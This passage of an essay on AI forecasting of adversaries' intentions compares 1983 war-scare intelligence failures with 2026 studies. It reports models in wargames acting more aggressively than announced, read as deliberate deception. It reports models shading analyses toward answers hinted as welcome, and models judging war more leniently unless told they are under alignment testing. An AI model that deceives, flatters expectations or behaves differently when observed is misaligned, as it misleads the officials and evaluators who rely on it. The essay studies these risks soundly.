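Payne considers the models generally accurate, but the lower end of the scale gives very different actions similar scores. A formal diplomatic protest is worth 3 points and a border incursion 50, so a model that predicted a protest would have counted as accurate if the opponent's troops had crossed the border. A full-scale conventional assault is worth 80, so even Claude's average error was larger than the 77-point gap between a protest and an invasion. Another useful comparison would be a forecaster that always predicted the opponent would repeat its last move.

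The worst errors came when an opponent changed its behaviour. In one game Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing about nuclear weapons, because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it threatened. GPT-5.2 then ordered several nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. In another game Gemini noted that repeated false alarms might hide a real attack, but just before the attack came it predicted only a threat. American analysts who took Soviet complaints for propaganda similarly assumed that strong words would not lead to action.

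Claude often acted more aggressively than it had announced, which Payne interprets as deliberate deception. GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", as if Claude had tried to be consistent and failed. GPT-5.2 apparently assumed that Claude had the aims it would have had in Claude's place, an error Jervis would have recognised.

One of Payne's scenarios closely resembles the situation people feared in 1983. A leader was told in a briefing that the enemy was preparing a massive first strike, that the side that struck first would probably survive, and that hesitation meant annihilation. Both sides seem to have received the same briefing, so each could have worked out that the other was acting from fear, but only by doubting a text that presented the threat as certain.

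Claude did doubt the briefing. On the first turn against Gemini, it said that its intelligence had "significant gaps" and that acting on a mistake could cause the attack it wanted to prevent. A few turns later it wrote that both sides might be "misreading defensive preparations as offensive first-strike positioning", and it chose to de-escalate. Reagan was moving towards this kind of reasoning in June 1984. But in the same scenario against GPT-5.2, Gemini took the briefing literally and launched an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth turn.

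Claude sometimes escalated even after noticing the danger. In a game against itself, it described an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then escalated massively, arguing that backing down would encourage every rival in the world. Its training text contains a lot about the security dilemma, so it is hard to say whether such passages show an understanding of the opponent or repeat familiar strategic writing that fitted the scene.

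Letting the two sides talk may help, but it also gives them more ways to threaten each other. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini played a repeated game based on the security dilemma. When they could exchange messages, they announced intentions, set up informal rules and recalled past cooperation, but they sometimes also spoke openly of dominance or preemption.

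### How the wording of a question changes the answer

An AI system may repeat a leader's existing opinion back to them. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested this by asking fourteen models to analyse hospital prices before and after a merger, using artificial data they had built so that they knew the merger's true effect. They worded some requests neutrally and hinted in others at which result would be welcome. The models most likely to find the right answer under neutral wording were often the ones that moved furthest from it when given a hint.

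The pressure in the hospital-price example resembles the pressure in assessing Soviet air units. If an official asked a model to summarise the evidence that Chinese complaints were propaganda, the wording would suggest the expected answer. Using the most capable model might not solve the problem and could make it worse. Defense One also describes a Princeton paper which found that chatbots' flattery gives people false confidence and keeps them within their existing biases. An official could therefore become much more confident without being better informed.

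Testing a model before using it may not reveal how it will behave. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100, in 32 different situations. The average was about 21, but it fell to about 7 when he added one sentence telling the model it was being tested for alignment with human values.

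The added sentence also changed which facts most affected the models' answers. The chance of winning had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 with it. The models gave less weight to the benefits of war, but not clearly more to civilian deaths. A defence ministry that tested a model openly could therefore approve one that weighed these facts differently in ordinary use. Chupilkin did not ask the models to judge a rival's intentions, so it is only a plausible guess that those judgments would shift in the same way.

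### Keeping a rejected explanation in view

The best argument for using AI to read a rival's intentions is that it can keep testing an explanation after everyone else has dismissed it. After the American agencies agreed in May 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no imminent danger, they explained away each new sign to the contrary. Software could keep the opposite view on file and check every new report against both views.

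*GroundWork* (2026) presents a tool of this kind. In its intelligence example, an analyst writes two competing judgments about the next five years, lays out the claims and evidence for each side by side, and then evaluates both against the same documents. The evidence for the tool consists of worked examples and expert comments, which show that the method is practical but not that analysts who use it reach better conclusions.

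There is better evidence that models can think of explanations. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, removed the experts' conclusions from 988 cases in fields such as medicine, finance and accident investigation, then asked 15 models to suggest hypotheses worth checking. An AI judge ranked the results, and its rankings agreed well with those of human experts. Hypotheses from three models, two versions of Claude and one of GPT, ranked above those drawn from the experts' own documents.

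None of the cases came from intelligence work. The closest field is probably accident investigation, where people also reconstruct events from incomplete records, and only one model beat the experts' hypotheses there. Structured analytic techniques of the kind that intelligence agencies teach helped some models but not others.

The analysts in 1984 had considered several explanations. Their main difficulty was that they had no description of how a frightened but cautious government would behave. An AI model could draft one in seconds. It could also make the detailed comparison of American and Soviet military movements that was still missing in 1990. Both jobs are tedious and easy for a person to check, so they are safer to give to a machine than the final judgment about what Moscow feared.

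Asking a model to speak as a Chinese official is riskier. The experiments on perspective-taking suggest that imagining a rival's view can harden existing beliefs, and a model's portrayal of a rival is also imagined, based on its training text. Much of that text about Chinese leaders' thinking will be what Beijing chose to publish or what foreigners guessed. The portrayal would be a poor substitute for travellers' accounts like those that reached Washington in 1983. Defense One quotes a warning that AI tools may discourage experienced analysts from relying on "gut feeling", which can be essential for spotting rare exceptions.

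Secrecy would limit any such tool, since it could compare only the documents its owners gave it. A model at the American intelligence centre in Börfink in 1983 would have lacked the most sensitive intercepts, as the staff did, and might still have produced a fluent and confident summary.

Researchers could test this on the war scare by giving a model the intelligence available in May 1984 and asking what Soviet leaders feared. But current models have very probably read later accounts of Able Archer, so a good answer might come from memory. *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (2026) instead uses an invented-style exercise with an answer key, in which models and novice analysts look for possible terrorist plots in ten documents. The war scare has no such key, because historians still disagree about the Soviet leadership's state of mind in November 1983.
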